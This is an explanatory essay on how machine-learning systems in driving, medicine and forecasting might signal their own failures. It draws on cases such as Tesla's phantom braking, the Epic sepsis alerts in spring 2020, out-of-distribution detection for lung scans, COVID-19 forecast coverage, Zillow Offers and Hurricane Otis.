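The ensemble's success with faulty networks is probably weaker evidence for self-triggered escalation than it looks. Grewal and colleagues took the failures from existing recordings and had to retrain the driving network to get uncertainty scores from it, so the scores seem to have come from non-faulty networks processing footage of another network's mistakes. That makes them closer to readings from a second sensor than to the failing system's own confidence. The ensemble may also partly have been detecting that the car was already off course, because the view becomes unusual as a badly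 trained network lets the car drift towards the edge of the road.

#### Disengagements at BMW

Kuhn treated the driving system as a black box, without using its confidence, and trained a separate classifier to tell recordings that ended in a disengagement from recordings that did not. The classifier was right 78.8% of the time using only the car's motion (such as its speed and steering angle), 79.6% using the system's planned paths, 85.1% using camera pictures, and 89.1% using all three.

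This is the most practically useful of the three results, because seven seconds is enough time for a supervising driver to look up and take over. Its weakness is that the classifier has to learn from earlier failures. If a car repeatedly fails at the same sort of junction, the classifier should learn to predict those failures. It offers much less protection against failures unlike any in its records, which are the ones designers did not foresee.

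Kuhn also proposed a use for monitoring that does not involve a person. He trained a separate monitor for each sensor to predict how well that sensor would perform, then gave less weight to sensors that seemed likely to do badly. This improved an object-detection network's performance by 4.6%. A car with radar could in principle rely on it more when glare blinds its cameras.

### From the simulator to the road

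The simulated cars only had to keep to the road on a closed track. They did not have to detect a stopped truck or predict whether a pedestrian would cross, and Grewal and colleagues leave urban driving to future work. Tesla's crashes with undetected vehicles involve a different task, detecting obstacles, and a network can be quite certain about the direction of the road while being wrong about whether something is on it.

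*Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used recordings of real junctions to study when a network would wrongly predict whether a road user would go straight, turn left, turn right or stop. In a test with five networks, the ordinary maximum-probability score and the total uncertainty were better at detecting wrong predictions than the disagreement between networks. Michelmore and colleagues had found the reverse for steering.

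The difference makes sense if the errors have different causes. A driver waiting at a junction could turn either way, and disagreement between networks does not measure that uncertainty. Disagreement did increase when Shao and colleagues moved their networks to junctions in other places, but it did not detect errors well enough on its own. The winning score from the 2018 simulator study would therefore have been the wrong choice for a car's path-prediction software. Shao and colleagues conclude that uncertainty is "promising" for detecting errors but "should be used with caution".

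The network in Grewal and colleagues' study is also small. It has only ten layers, and an ensemble of five takes 2.5 milliseconds per picture on a desktop computer. Running five copies of a much larger driving model in a car would need far more hardware and might take longer. These experiments are best read as early evidence that a score can rise before a failure, but they don't establish that the same scores work on the end-to-end models that companies have since put on the road.

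#### How the researchers set their thresholds

Grewal and colleagues fitted each threshold to scores from uneventful sunny driving, so that a chosen share of normal readings would set off an alarm. This avoided the most obvious form of hindsight, because they did not use the failures to fit the thresholds. But they then tried five shares and reported the one that worked best for each detector in the test. They chose the ensemble sizes and dropout settings the same way. The published figures are therefore somewhat optimistic, though much less so than if they had fitted the thresholds to the failures.

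Fitting the threshold only to sunny driving causes a different problem outside the simulator. Real cars drive in rain and darkness every day, mostly without incident, and the monitor might flag all of those trips. A threshold fitted to every condition the car normally handles would be less sensitive to the mild fog that sometimes causes the car to fail.

Even at the intended rate, false alarms would be a nuisance in traffic. The ensembles' threshold was meant to flag one normal reading in 1,000, or about 3.6 false alarms per hour if each reading covers one second. Monte Carlo dropout and SelfOracle did best with a threshold meant to flag one in 100, or 36 per hour. If Kuhn's predictor made a new judgement every ten seconds, a false-alarm rate of 15% would produce 54 per hour. Merging consecutive alarms would reduce these numbers, though perhaps not enough for a driver to keep taking the alarms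 seriously.

### What false braking has cost

False alarms matter most when the car acts on them itself. The largest official record of this comes from another Tesla investigation, which NHTSA opened in February 2022 into complaints of "phantom braking", in which cars slowed suddenly on open roads while using adaptive cruise control or a more advanced driver-assistance feature. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla.

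The inquiry covered 695,000 cars and, after NHTSA removed duplicates, about 25,900 incidents. A car at highway speed typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Many drivers reported sunny weather and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely. NHTSA identified no collisions.

Losing 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 m/s², slightly more than the Uber car in Tempe would have needed to stop in time if it had started braking 4.2 seconds before impact. Tesla's drivers experienced thousands of unnecessary brakings about as hard as the braking that might have saved a life in Tempe, and no crash is known to have followed. If each incident carried the same independent risk of a crash, zero crashes in 25,900 incidents would put that risk below about 1 in 8,600,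 with 95% confidence.

This is good evidence that moderate false braking is less dangerous than engineers might fear, at least on highways with a driver ready to override it. It only partly applies to driverless cars, because a robotaxi has no driver to press the accelerator after a second or two, and the next car is often much closer in a city. Cruise's eight collisions after unexpected braking illustrate the risk.

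The figures also don't give a rate, because NHTSA's closing document contains no mileage. Complaints rose around the time of a recall, the opening of the inquiry and several media reports, so publicity affected the count. Many drivers probably never complained. But regulators are more likely to learn of crashes than of brief slowdowns, so the absence of collisions is more credible than the number of incidents.

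NHTSA noted that closing the inquiry is not a finding that no defect exists. In February and March 2022, Tesla released two software updates aimed at unexpected braking. Incident reports later fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025, with 3 in the first half of 2026.

#### Fewer false alarms, or more misses?

Complaints may have fallen because Tesla's software became better at telling shadows from obstacles, or only because Tesla raised the threshold for braking, which would also make the software miss more obstacles.

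Both Tesla investigations also involve the mid-2021 change from radar and cameras to cameras alone. NHTSA notes that some of the phantom-braking data coincided with this change, which also prompted Tesla to build its visibility monitor. NHTSA considers one document that Tesla had already given it, titled "Radar Saves Us", particularly relevant to the nine crashes. Radar offered the kind of independent comparison that exposed the false readings in aircraft. Without it, Tesla's system has to determine from the camera images alone whether an obstacle is real and whether the images are good enough to tell.

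In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla to list every change since April 2023 that reduced false braking or slowing in poor visibility, and to say whether each one altered the share of real hazards the system detected. Tesla requested six more weeks to answer this question.

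## Clinical models: patients and scans unlike the training data

A hospital model handles many patients a day, so its operators can look for warning signs across the group as well as in individual patients, while a driving monitor checks one stretch of road at a time.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical models degrade, distinguishes anomalies, which are single novel inputs, from shifts across many inputs. A knee X-ray sent to a model that reads chest X-rays is an anomaly. A shift can happen even if every patient looks ordinary. If a ward that usually has five feverish patients now has 25, each may closely resemble patients in the training data, and only the number is unusual.

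Guan and colleagues sort shifts by what changes:

- In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes, but the same findings still point to the same diagnosis. For example, a hospital with young patients might adopt a model trained on elderly ones.
- In label shift, the disease becomes more or less common, as in an outbreak.
- In concept shift, the same findings come to mean something different.

A fixed model's confidence and its novelty score depend only on the input. Two patients with identical records get identical scores, even if one had a bacterial infection in 2019 and the other caught a new virus in 2020. Neither score can flag a change in what the findings mean if the findings themselves stay the same.

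### Sepsis alerts in spring 2020

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs. The Epic Sepsis Model, a proprietary product used in hundreds of US hospitals, calculates a score from a patient's electronic record, including vital signs such as temperature. Staff get an alert if the score reaches a threshold.

The University of Michigan's hospital switched these alerts off in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Its committee for clinical AI made the decision after nurses reported too many alerts. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the alerts spurious and attribute them to a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Before the pandemic, a fever in a very sick patient was a fairly good sign of a bacterial infection, but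 in April 2020 many feverish patients had a virus instead.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, measured the increase. They used a threshold of 6, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case. The table gives daily figures for selected weeks.

| Week starting (days after first case) | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
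|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From the week starting 21 days before the first case to the week starting 21 days after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, but the number of alerts rose by 43%.

#### Were the extra alerts wrong?

Nobody has shown how many of the alerts were accurate. Wong and colleagues did not check, and they attribute the higher share to cancelled elective surgery and sicker remaining patients. Cancelled surgery can explain only part of the rise. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the share would have risen from 9% to 14%, not 21%. The 410 alerts a day beyond that 14% must have come from patients who were sicker than usual or whom the model misjudged.

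More than a quarter of the patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, so the word "spurious" may be too strong for some of the alerts. But even a correct alert would have prompted a response that hospitals had designed for bacterial infections. The two papers share an author, Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan, so they are not independent.

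#### Did any single score look unsure?

No one has published the individual scores. If the extra alerts had clustered just above the threshold, that would suggest low confidence, but the counts don't show whether they did.

A single false alert in April 2020 would not have stood out to a nurse anyway, because the nurse had probably seen many before. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that in a test at a large academic centre, the Epic model had an AUROC of 0.63, missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* describes a better model, with an AUROC of 0.86, that still raised six false alerts for every true one.

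The total number of alerts is therefore the only warning sign on record. It's unknown whether the model's confidence was low, or whether a novelty detector would have picked out the COVID-19 patients at these hospitals, but researchers have tested detectors on similar records elsewhere.

### Unfamiliar patients in hospital records

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained models to predict whether a patient in intensive care would die in hospital, using the first 48 hours of data. They used two sets of records, one from a hospital in Boston (21,139 stays) and one from hospitals across the United States (38,072 stays). For each stay, they calculated 588 features from 14 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure.

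They then compared the uncertainty of ordinary networks, ensembles and several related methods on familiar and unfamiliar patients. They also included two simple novelty detectors.

In one test, Ulmer and colleagues corrupted records by multiplying one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, as a misplaced decimal point might. Most models became more confident as the error grew, and their AUROC for detecting the corrupted records fell well below 0.5. Hein and colleagues' theorem about extreme inputs predicts this. Both novelty detectors avoided the problem, and a simple check for impossible values would too.

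In another test, the researchers left one group of patients out of the training data and checked whether the model was less certain about that group. They tried groups defined by sex, ethnicity, diagnosis and type of admission. Only newborns stood out, and an alarm would have been useful for them because the networks' predictions were worse than chance. For every other group, uncertainty was a poor guide to which patients were unlike the training data, and the simple novelty detectors also performed poorly.

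#### How much harm would the missed groups have done?

Flagging every unfamiliar patient would have helped less than it might seem, because many of the predictions were still good. When Ulmer and colleagues left Black patients out of the Boston training data, the ordinary network ranked those patients' risk of death with an AUROC of 0.85, the same as for patients in general, so most alarms for them would have been false. The models also worked well when trained on one set of records and applied to the other.

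Emergency admissions are the more worrying case. The ordinary network's AUROC for predicting their deaths was only 0.74, and its uncertainty was barely better than chance at marking them as unfamiliar. But emergencies made up 87% of the Boston patients, so excluding them left only about one patient in seven for training. The small training set may account for some of the lost accuracy, and hospitals are unlikely to build a model this way. Still, the predictions for emergency patients got worse, and no signal reliably marked those patients as unfamiliar.

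#### Detectors chosen for the data

Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues, including Cinà, reported a more hopeful follow-up in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (2021). They accepted that a model's own uncertainty was a poor signal and tested only separate detectors, using intensive-care records from Amsterdam. They argued that hospitals should choose a detector by testing it on groups of patients that the model isn't meant for.

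The best of the six detectors was a normalizing flow, a network that learns a reversible mapping between patient records and a simple bell curve, so it can calculate how probable a new record is. The prediction model was meant for patients about to leave intensive care, and the flow separated them almost perfectly from patients still four or five days from discharge. It also picked out patients on two heart and blood-pressure drugs, with an AUROC of up to 0.98.

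The flow then scored above 0.90 on 130 patients with confirmed COVID-19 and on 140 suspected cases. Three other detectors scored above 0.70 on the confirmed cases. Because the flow had also succeeded on the other groups, a hospital could have run those tests before 2020 and chosen the right detector without having seen a COVID-19 patient.

Zadorozhny and colleagues did not retest Ulmer and colleagues' finding about uncertainty, so this result doesn't contradict it. The result does suggest that simple novelty detectors were too weak a standard for comparison. However, the COVID-19 records came from a separate national data collection, so the flow may partly have detected differences in how staff recorded the data. Zadorozhny and colleagues also did not report whether the prediction model was wrong about the patients that the flow flagged.

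An AUROC of 0.90 is also modest for an alarm on individual patients. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary patients would flag only about 30% of those with COVID-19.

For models that use hospital records, the model's own confidence is a poor warning that a patient is unlike those it was trained on. A separate detector can work if the patient's measurements differ enough from the training data and the hospital has tested the detector on its own data.

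### Silent failures in lung scans

The gap between confidence and novelty detection is easier to measure in medical images. In *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (2022), González, Gotkowski and colleagues trained a network to outline damaged areas of the lung on CT scans. They used 160 scans of COVID-19 patients from several countries for training and kept 39 similar scans for testing.

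The network often outlined lung damage from COVID-19 incorrectly on scans from other sources. This damage can appear as many scattered patches, so even a radiologist may not notice the errors at once.

Their detector works as follows.

1. It cuts the scan into overlapping blocks and runs each through the network.
2. It takes the features from the middle of the network and averages neighbouring values until fewer than 10,000 numbers remain.
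3. It calculates the Mahalanobis distance between these numbers and those from the training scans.
4. It combines the blocks' distances into a single score for the scan.
5. It flags the scan if the score is higher than for 95% of the training scans.

The table compares this detector with the network's own confidence, measured by the maximum-probability score. "Missed" is the share of unfamiliar scans that each method classified as familiar. The last two rows come from separate networks that outline parts of the body on MRI scans.

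| Unfamiliar scans | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, distance | Missed, confidence | Missed, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two public lung collections, combined | 0.61 | 0.96 | 84% | 4% |
| Familiar scans with added image faults | 0.55 | 0.83 | 94% | 45% |
| Familiar scans, resized, rotated or moved | 0.56 | 0.89 | 89% | 24% |
| In-house scans, COVID-19 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 42% | 14% |
| In-house scans, mostly other lung diseases | 0.87 | 0.92 | 62% | 18% |
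| Spleen scans | 0.89 | 0.96 | 85% | 7% |
| Colon scans | 0.89 | 0.98 | 81% | 0% |
| MRI of the hippocampus (part of the brain) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| MRI of the prostate | 0.74 | 1.00 | 82% | 0% |

The distance score did at least as well as confidence in every row. Confidence ranked spleen and colon scans fairly well (AUROC 0.89), but the threshold still let more than 80% of them through, even though the network was meant to outline lung damage.

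#### Unfamiliar but correct, familiar but wrong

González and colleagues also compared each outline with one drawn by experts, using the Dice score. This is twice the overlapping area divided by the sum of the two areas, so 1 is a perfect match. They counted scores below 0.6 as poor. On the two public collections, only the distance score flagged the poorly outlined scans.

The detector also flagged many scans that the network had outlined well. On the in-house scans, the network did much worse for patients with other lung diseases than for those with COVID-19, but the distances were similar for both groups. The detector could identify scans from a different source, but not whether the difference affected the network's accuracy.

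The problem was reversed on familiar scans. In some, the network badly outlined lesions that were unusually small or different from those in the training data, but the scans' distances were normal. Two other uncertainty methods did not reliably identify poor outlines either, so these failures belong under "neither".

The results also depend on the detector's settings. When González and colleagues took the features from the network's final layers, the AUROC fell to 0.50. With a different network design, the best version detected every unfamiliar scan, but its reported error rate implies that it also flagged about three-quarters of the familiar test scans. Hospitals would need to check such a detector on their own ordinary scans before relying on it.

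Distance scores have worked on other kinds of medical data. Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, tested models that classify skin lesions, lung sounds and the tremor of Parkinson's disease. Accuracy fell by 18 to 76 percentage points on new data of a similar kind. The skin model labelled every photograph of a face as a vascular lesion. Distance scores and a related method distinguished familiar from unfamiliar data with over 95% accuracy in most cases. People shown a confidence score based on such a detector tended to disregard results with low scores.

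The lung scans are a case of detectable novelty. The model's confidence was usually too high to reveal unfamiliar scans, but a separate check on the same data could have caught most of them. González and colleagues reconstructed this signal from archived scans, and no patient's care depended on the result. In practice, warning time would rarely be a problem, because a flagged scan can usually wait for a radiologist.

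### Eye screening in Thailand: a system that did decline

In Thai clinics, Google tested a program that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. According to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, patients could wait up to 10 weeks for a result under the old procedure, and the program was meant to deliver one in 10 minutes.

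The program rejected photographs that it classified as too poor to read. Like Tesla's visibility monitor, this check measured image quality, not confidence in a diagnosis. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics and found that the quality threshold did not suit the conditions there. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that the check rejected between 8% and 39% of images in a Thai study at several sites, and mentions poor lighting as one of the problems.

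The rejections affected patients as well as nurses. At first, an unreadable photograph meant an automatic referral to an eye specialist. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* describes concerns about the time, cost and travel this could involve. Slow internet connections also delayed screening and sometimes forced clinics to reschedule appointments, but a different quality threshold would not have solved that problem.

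It is unclear how many of these referrals were unnecessary. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports that 2,412 of the 7,651 patients in a trial (31.5%) were referred, but this figure combines referrals for eye disease, poor eyesight and unreadable photographs. The program's accuracy for sight-threatening disease was 94.7%, but nobody has published how often it would have graded the rejected photographs correctly.

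Declining to grade a bad photograph was still reasonable, because a program that guesses can report healthy eyes in someone with a treatable disease. But the clinics' ordinary working conditions triggered the check too often, and each rejection could mean an extra trip for the patient.

Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* explains that specialists began reviewing the unreadable photographs, so patients no longer got an automatic referral. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's rule, this lowers L, the burden of asking, which makes the same quality check easier to justify even if it rejects just as many photographs.

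### Monitoring the whole patient population

Hospitals now have many more AI models to monitor. Guan and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed 1,016 medical devices that use AI by March 2025. They also write that researchers and companies have only recently begun to recognise the importance of checking models after deployment.

A hospital can check a model's output in two ways. If the true diagnoses are available, it can calculate the model's accuracy and compare it with the accuracy in the original tests. This is more direct, but the diagnoses may arrive late or never. Otherwise, it can compare the model's recent outputs with earlier ones, for example by counting a sepsis model's alerts. This is faster but harder to interpret, because a surge in alerts could mean that more patients have sepsis or that the model is wrong more often.

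Hospitals can also monitor a model's inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024), Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, most of them FDA scientists, gave each image a novelty score and tracked the scores on control charts, a method borrowed from factories. One common chart raises an alarm when a value is more than three standard deviations from its usual average. Another adds up small deviations over time, so a slight but lasting change eventually triggers an alarm.

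In a simulation with 100 chest X-rays a day, the share of unfamiliar images rose from 0–1% to 3–5%, and the system detected the change within two days. Two days can be enough because that many unfamiliar images rarely turn up by chance. If 1% of images are normally unfamiliar, a simplified calculation gives four or more on about one day in 50, and on two days in a row about once in 2,800 pairs of days.

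The simulation was a fairly easy test. Its detector was trained to tell chest X-rays from other kinds of medical image, and did so with 99.5% accuracy. A new disease that appears on otherwise ordinary chest X-rays would be harder to detect.

#### Would a control chart have beaten Michigan's nurses?

Wong and colleagues' figures allow a rough test of an alarm set at three standard deviations above the average number of alerts. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the 24 hospitals averaged 921 alerts a day, and the weekly figures had a standard deviation of 42, which puts the limit at about 1,047. Alerts reached 1,042 a day in the week starting on day 14, just under the limit, and 1,363 a week later. The alarm would have sounded in that fourth week, about when Michigan switched the model off.

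A chart of the share of patients with alerts would have crossed its limit sooner, in the week starting on day 7, when the share reached 10.6% against a limit of about 10.3%. But the number of alerts had not increased by then. The share rose only because there were fewer patients, so the chart would have detected the drop in patients before any problem with the model.

These calculations use weekly averages across 24 hospitals. A single hospital's numbers would fluctuate more, while daily figures might reveal a change sooner. Still, the nurses' complaints seem to have revealed the problem about as quickly as a standard chart of the alert count would have. A chart would be more useful when staff have no reason to complain, such as when a model starts to miss patients instead of raising too many alerts.

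#### Combining weak signals

An imperfect novelty detector is also more useful when monitoring many patients together. Suppose that a detector flags 1% of ordinary patients and 30% of those with COVID-19, as estimated above for the Amsterdam flow. It would miss most COVID-19 patients. But if one patient in five had the disease, the share of all patients flagged would rise from 1% to 6.8%, and a hospital with a few hundred patients would soon notice.

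The alarm doesn't protect the first patients, because the hospital needs data from enough patients to see a pattern. It also doesn't identify which predictions are wrong. Michigan responded by switching off every sepsis alert, including any that would have been right.

Slow changes are harder to notice than a pandemic. Guan and colleagues describe a study that followed seven models for predicting acute kidney injury over nine years. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but the risks they predicted drifted away from the true rates. A hospital that checked only the AUROC, which measures ranking, would have missed the drift, and staff who acted on a fixed risk threshold would have treated the wrong number of patients.

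The model can also change. In another study in the review, researchers gave GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, the same radiology exam questions several months apart, and it chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of that may be random variation, since language models can answer the same question differently on the same day. A hospital can distinguish random variation from a change in the model by regularly running a fixed set of old cases through it several times. Because the cases stay the same, any lasting change in the answers must come from the model.

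## Forecasting: stated error ranges when conditions change

Forecasters nearly always find out whether they were right, because the date in the forecast eventually arrives, whereas a hospital may never find out whether a model's diagnosis was right. Forecasters also tend to publish their confidence, usually as a range, with a wider range expressing less confidence. For example, "between 8,000 and 12,000 new cases next week, with 95% confidence" means that the forecaster sees a 5% chance of a number outside those limits.

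Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges. If 95% ranges are well calibrated, their coverage should be about 95%. A forecaster could reach 100% coverage by making every range extremely wide, so evaluators also use scores that penalise wide ranges.

### Recent misses as an alarm

If a forecaster's 95% ranges are sound and the errors are independent, the chance of exactly k misses in ten forecasts is

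C(10, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k forecasts out of ten. Adding these chances together shows how surprising a run of misses is.

| Misses in ten forecasts | Chance if the ranges are sound |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | 1 in 12 |
| 3 or more | 1 in 87 |
| 4 or more | 1 in 970 |
| 5 or more | 1 in 16,000 |

Five misses in ten are therefore strong evidence that the ranges are too narrow. An alarm set at two misses would go off in about one in 12 batches of ten even if the ranges were wide enough.

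This alarm needs only past forecasts and their outcomes and, unlike a score calculated from the inputs alone, it can detect a concept shift.

Errors often share a cause, though. If a virus spreads unexpectedly fast across ten neighbouring states, all ten forecasts may miss for the same reason, and the ten misses are little more evidence than one. The alarm also can't be raised until outcomes are known. A team that forecasts four weeks ahead learns of its first miss four weeks after making the forecast, and by then it may have issued several more with the same flaw.

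### COVID-19 cases in the United States

During the pandemic, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from dozens of teams and combined them into an ensemble. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the ensemble's case forecasts. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams, made one to four weeks ahead. The table shows how the 95% ranges performed.

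| Period | Cases | Result for the 95% ranges |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Rising into the winter wave | Ensemble coverage across states and territories under 50%, even one week ahead |
| January 2021 | Falling after the winter peak | National cases outside the ensemble's range beyond one week ahead |
| Summer 2021 | Rising with the Delta variant | Coverage fell below 50% |
| December 2021 | Rising with the Omicron variant | Cases in most places outside the ensemble's range at every distance |
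| Low points between waves | Low and steady | Highest coverage of any phase for nearly all teams |

Coverage was therefore worst when conditions were changing quickly, which is when hospitals and officials most needed a forecast. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that coverage also dropped when flu hospitalisations were changing quickly. Over the whole 2022–23 season, the flu ensemble's 95% ranges contained 86% of outcomes one week ahead and 78% four weeks ahead.

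#### Did the ranges widen before the turns?

Coverage fell when conditions changed, so the stated error ranges did not widen enough. The coverage figures cannot show whether the ranges widened a little, which might still have been a useful warning.

The forecast directions suggest that teams were often confident at the wrong times. Lopez and colleagues counted a forecast as "increasing" if its whole 50% range lay above the latest case count, which implies at least a 75% chance of a rise. Teams made such forecasts most often for weeks when cases were peaking. In the major waves, the ensemble often showed a possible or probable change, but cases then changed faster than it had forecast.

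The Hub also ran a simple baseline that used the latest weekly count as its central forecast for the next four weeks. Only seven of 22 teams beat it overall at state level. Although it never predicted a rise or a fall, it did better than most teams while cases were rising or falling because its ranges were wider. Wide ranges better reflect the uncertainty in such periods, but they work as a warning only if they are narrower at other times.

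A general novelty detector would have had the opposite problem, because with no data on the virus from earlier years, it might reasonably have flagged every week of the pandemic.

#### An alarm that went off a year early

Recent misses gave a much clearer signal. The CDC checked coverage as outcomes came in, so the low figure for November 2020 was recorded at the time. That figure stood out even if the states' errors were so closely linked that their forecasts amounted to only five independent ones. The chance that three or more of five well-calibrated ranges would miss is about 1 in 860, so a weekly check for that many misses would probably have raised no false alarm during the whole evaluation.

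A miss in a one-week forecast can be seen after a week, and each of these waves grew for longer than that. The CDC therefore had a short time in which it could have widened the ranges or taken the forecasts down. It stopped posting them in December 2021, after coverage had fallen in several more surges. As with the sepsis alerts in spring 2020, the failure was visible in the totals, but here the organisation took about 13 months to respond.

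Correcting the forecasts would have been harder than withdrawing them. Teams generally predicted too few cases while cases were rising and too many while they were falling. A correction that added cases because recent forecasts had been too low would have helped until the peak and then made the forecasts worse. Widening the range in both directions avoids this problem but makes the forecast less informative.

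One team combined three machine-learning models into a forecast called LNQ-ens1 and reset the models' weights by hand each week based on how each had performed the week before. LNQ-ens1 was the only forecast with coverage of at least 90% at the national, state and county levels, and its coverage stayed close to 95% in every phase. But the team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave, and Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether the weekly adjustment or something else explained the forecast's success.

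### Zillow Offers: prices that take months to check

An error in a case forecast shows up within weeks, but Zillow, a US property-listings company, had to wait much longer to check its forecasts of house prices. Its Zillow Offers business, which began in 2018, bought homes directly from their owners and resold them. To decide what to pay, it had to predict prices more than six months ahead, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*.

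In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). On 2 November, it announced that it would close Zillow Offers, its home-buying business (Zillow, 2021). It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for homes that quarter than it now expected to sell them for. That is about $31,000 for each home it bought in the quarter, or 8% of the average price of the homes it sold. The division that included Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax that quarter, compared with about $118 million in the first half of the year.

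Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". The company's announcement does not include the size of the error it expected or any confidence levels for its models' price estimates. The models may have produced ranges that were too narrow, or managers may have relied on central estimates despite wide ranges. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether low confidence could have stopped the purchases.

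#### What was visible before the closure

The most obvious outward sign was that Zillow was buying three homes for every one it sold. Two weeks before the closure, it paused new purchases for the rest of the year. AP's *Zillow to stop home-flipping amid pricing 'unpredictability'* reports that the company blamed a backlog in renovations and other work, caused by shortages of labour and supplies. A backlog also makes forecasting harder, because a home that waits longer for renovation will sell later, when its price is less predictable.

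Zillow could have measured its recent error without waiting for homes to sell. The $304 million reduction was based on new estimates of selling prices, not on completed sales. If Zillow had regularly compared the latest estimate for each home with the one it used when buying, it could have seen a growing gap much sooner than sales would have shown it. Learning the result of one purchase took six months, and at the third quarter's rate, Zillow would have bought another 19,000 homes in that time.

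The share of owners who accepted its offers might have given an even faster signal. Owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high, so a company whose forecasts are right on average across all homes can still overpay for the ones it buys. An unexplained rise in acceptances could show up within days, though it could also have a harmless cause, such as owners being in a hurry to move.

These signals probably existed, or Zillow could have computed them, so the case passes the first test. The second is unresolved, because we would need to know how much the signals moved in ordinary quarters to judge whether they stood out. Someone could certainly act, since managers could stop buying. The clearest problem was the warning time, because purchases continued after the alarm. When Zillow announced the closure, it expected to lose a further $240 million to $265 million, mainly on homes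 it had not yet finished buying.

### Hurricane Otis: a one-in-four chance

Weather forecasters get feedback within hours, but a hurricane can become dangerous just as fast. Hurricane Otis came ashore near Acapulco, Mexico, shortly after midnight on 25 October 2023 as a Category 5 storm, the strongest class, with winds of about 165 mph. At least 50 people died, according to *What Factors Caused the Rapid Intensification Forecast Failure of the Hurricane Otis* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

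Thirty hours earlier, Otis was a tropical storm with 50 mph winds. The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Otis Intermediate Advisory Number 6A* (2023) forecast that it would be near hurricane strength, which begins at 74 mph, when it reached land. The Royal Meteorological Society's *Otis teaches a terrifying lesson in rapid hurricane intensification* reports that the forecast about 24 hours before landfall was for 70 mph winds. Even the hurricane warning issued the next morning was for a Category 1 storm.

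#### Which forecasts dissented?

The conference paper *Hurricane Otis* reports that 30 hours before landfall, no operational numerical model predicted that Otis would become a hurricane. Anyone who measured confidence by the models' agreement would have been falsely reassured. But SHIPS, a statistical tool, gave a 25% chance of rapid intensification, and several experimental high-resolution ensembles showed more than a trivial chance of hurricane-force winds near Acapulco.

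The 25% is a recorded signal, which the National Hurricane Center used in a bulletin on 24 October, citing the "1 in 4 chance" as a reason to put its forecast at the high end of the models' range. The experimental ensembles are weaker evidence unless they rarely produce similar warnings for storms that stay weak.

A forecast of a 25% chance is also not wrong merely because the event happened. By the escalation rule, a precaution is worth taking at 25% if the harm it would prevent is more than four times its cost. For a metropolitan area of over a million people, a 25% chance would justify a good deal of preparation.

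But the 25% was for a much smaller event than the one that occurred. Rapid intensification usually means a gain of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. Otis had winds of about 45 knots, so that minimum gain would have made it a Category 1 hurricane with winds of about 85 mph. It gained about 100 knots in 30 hours and became a Category 5 hurricane. People in Acapulco could not have known from the 25% figure to prepare for a storm that strong.

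#### An ordinary storm with an extraordinary result

Local 10's *Nightmare scenario* (2023) notes that the few hurricanes on record near Acapulco had never exceeded Category 1, so the outcome was unprecedented for the area. But a novelty detector examines the conditions when the forecast is made, and it may have found little to flag a day before landfall, when those conditions were a fairly weak tropical storm over warm water.

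Forecasters also had few observations of Otis or the upper ocean beneath it, and *Hurricane Otis* names this as one cause of the models' failure. Missing data can itself be a warning, because forecasters know about it before the storm intensifies. But the lack of data would not stand out much if they often had similarly little information about storms in the same region.

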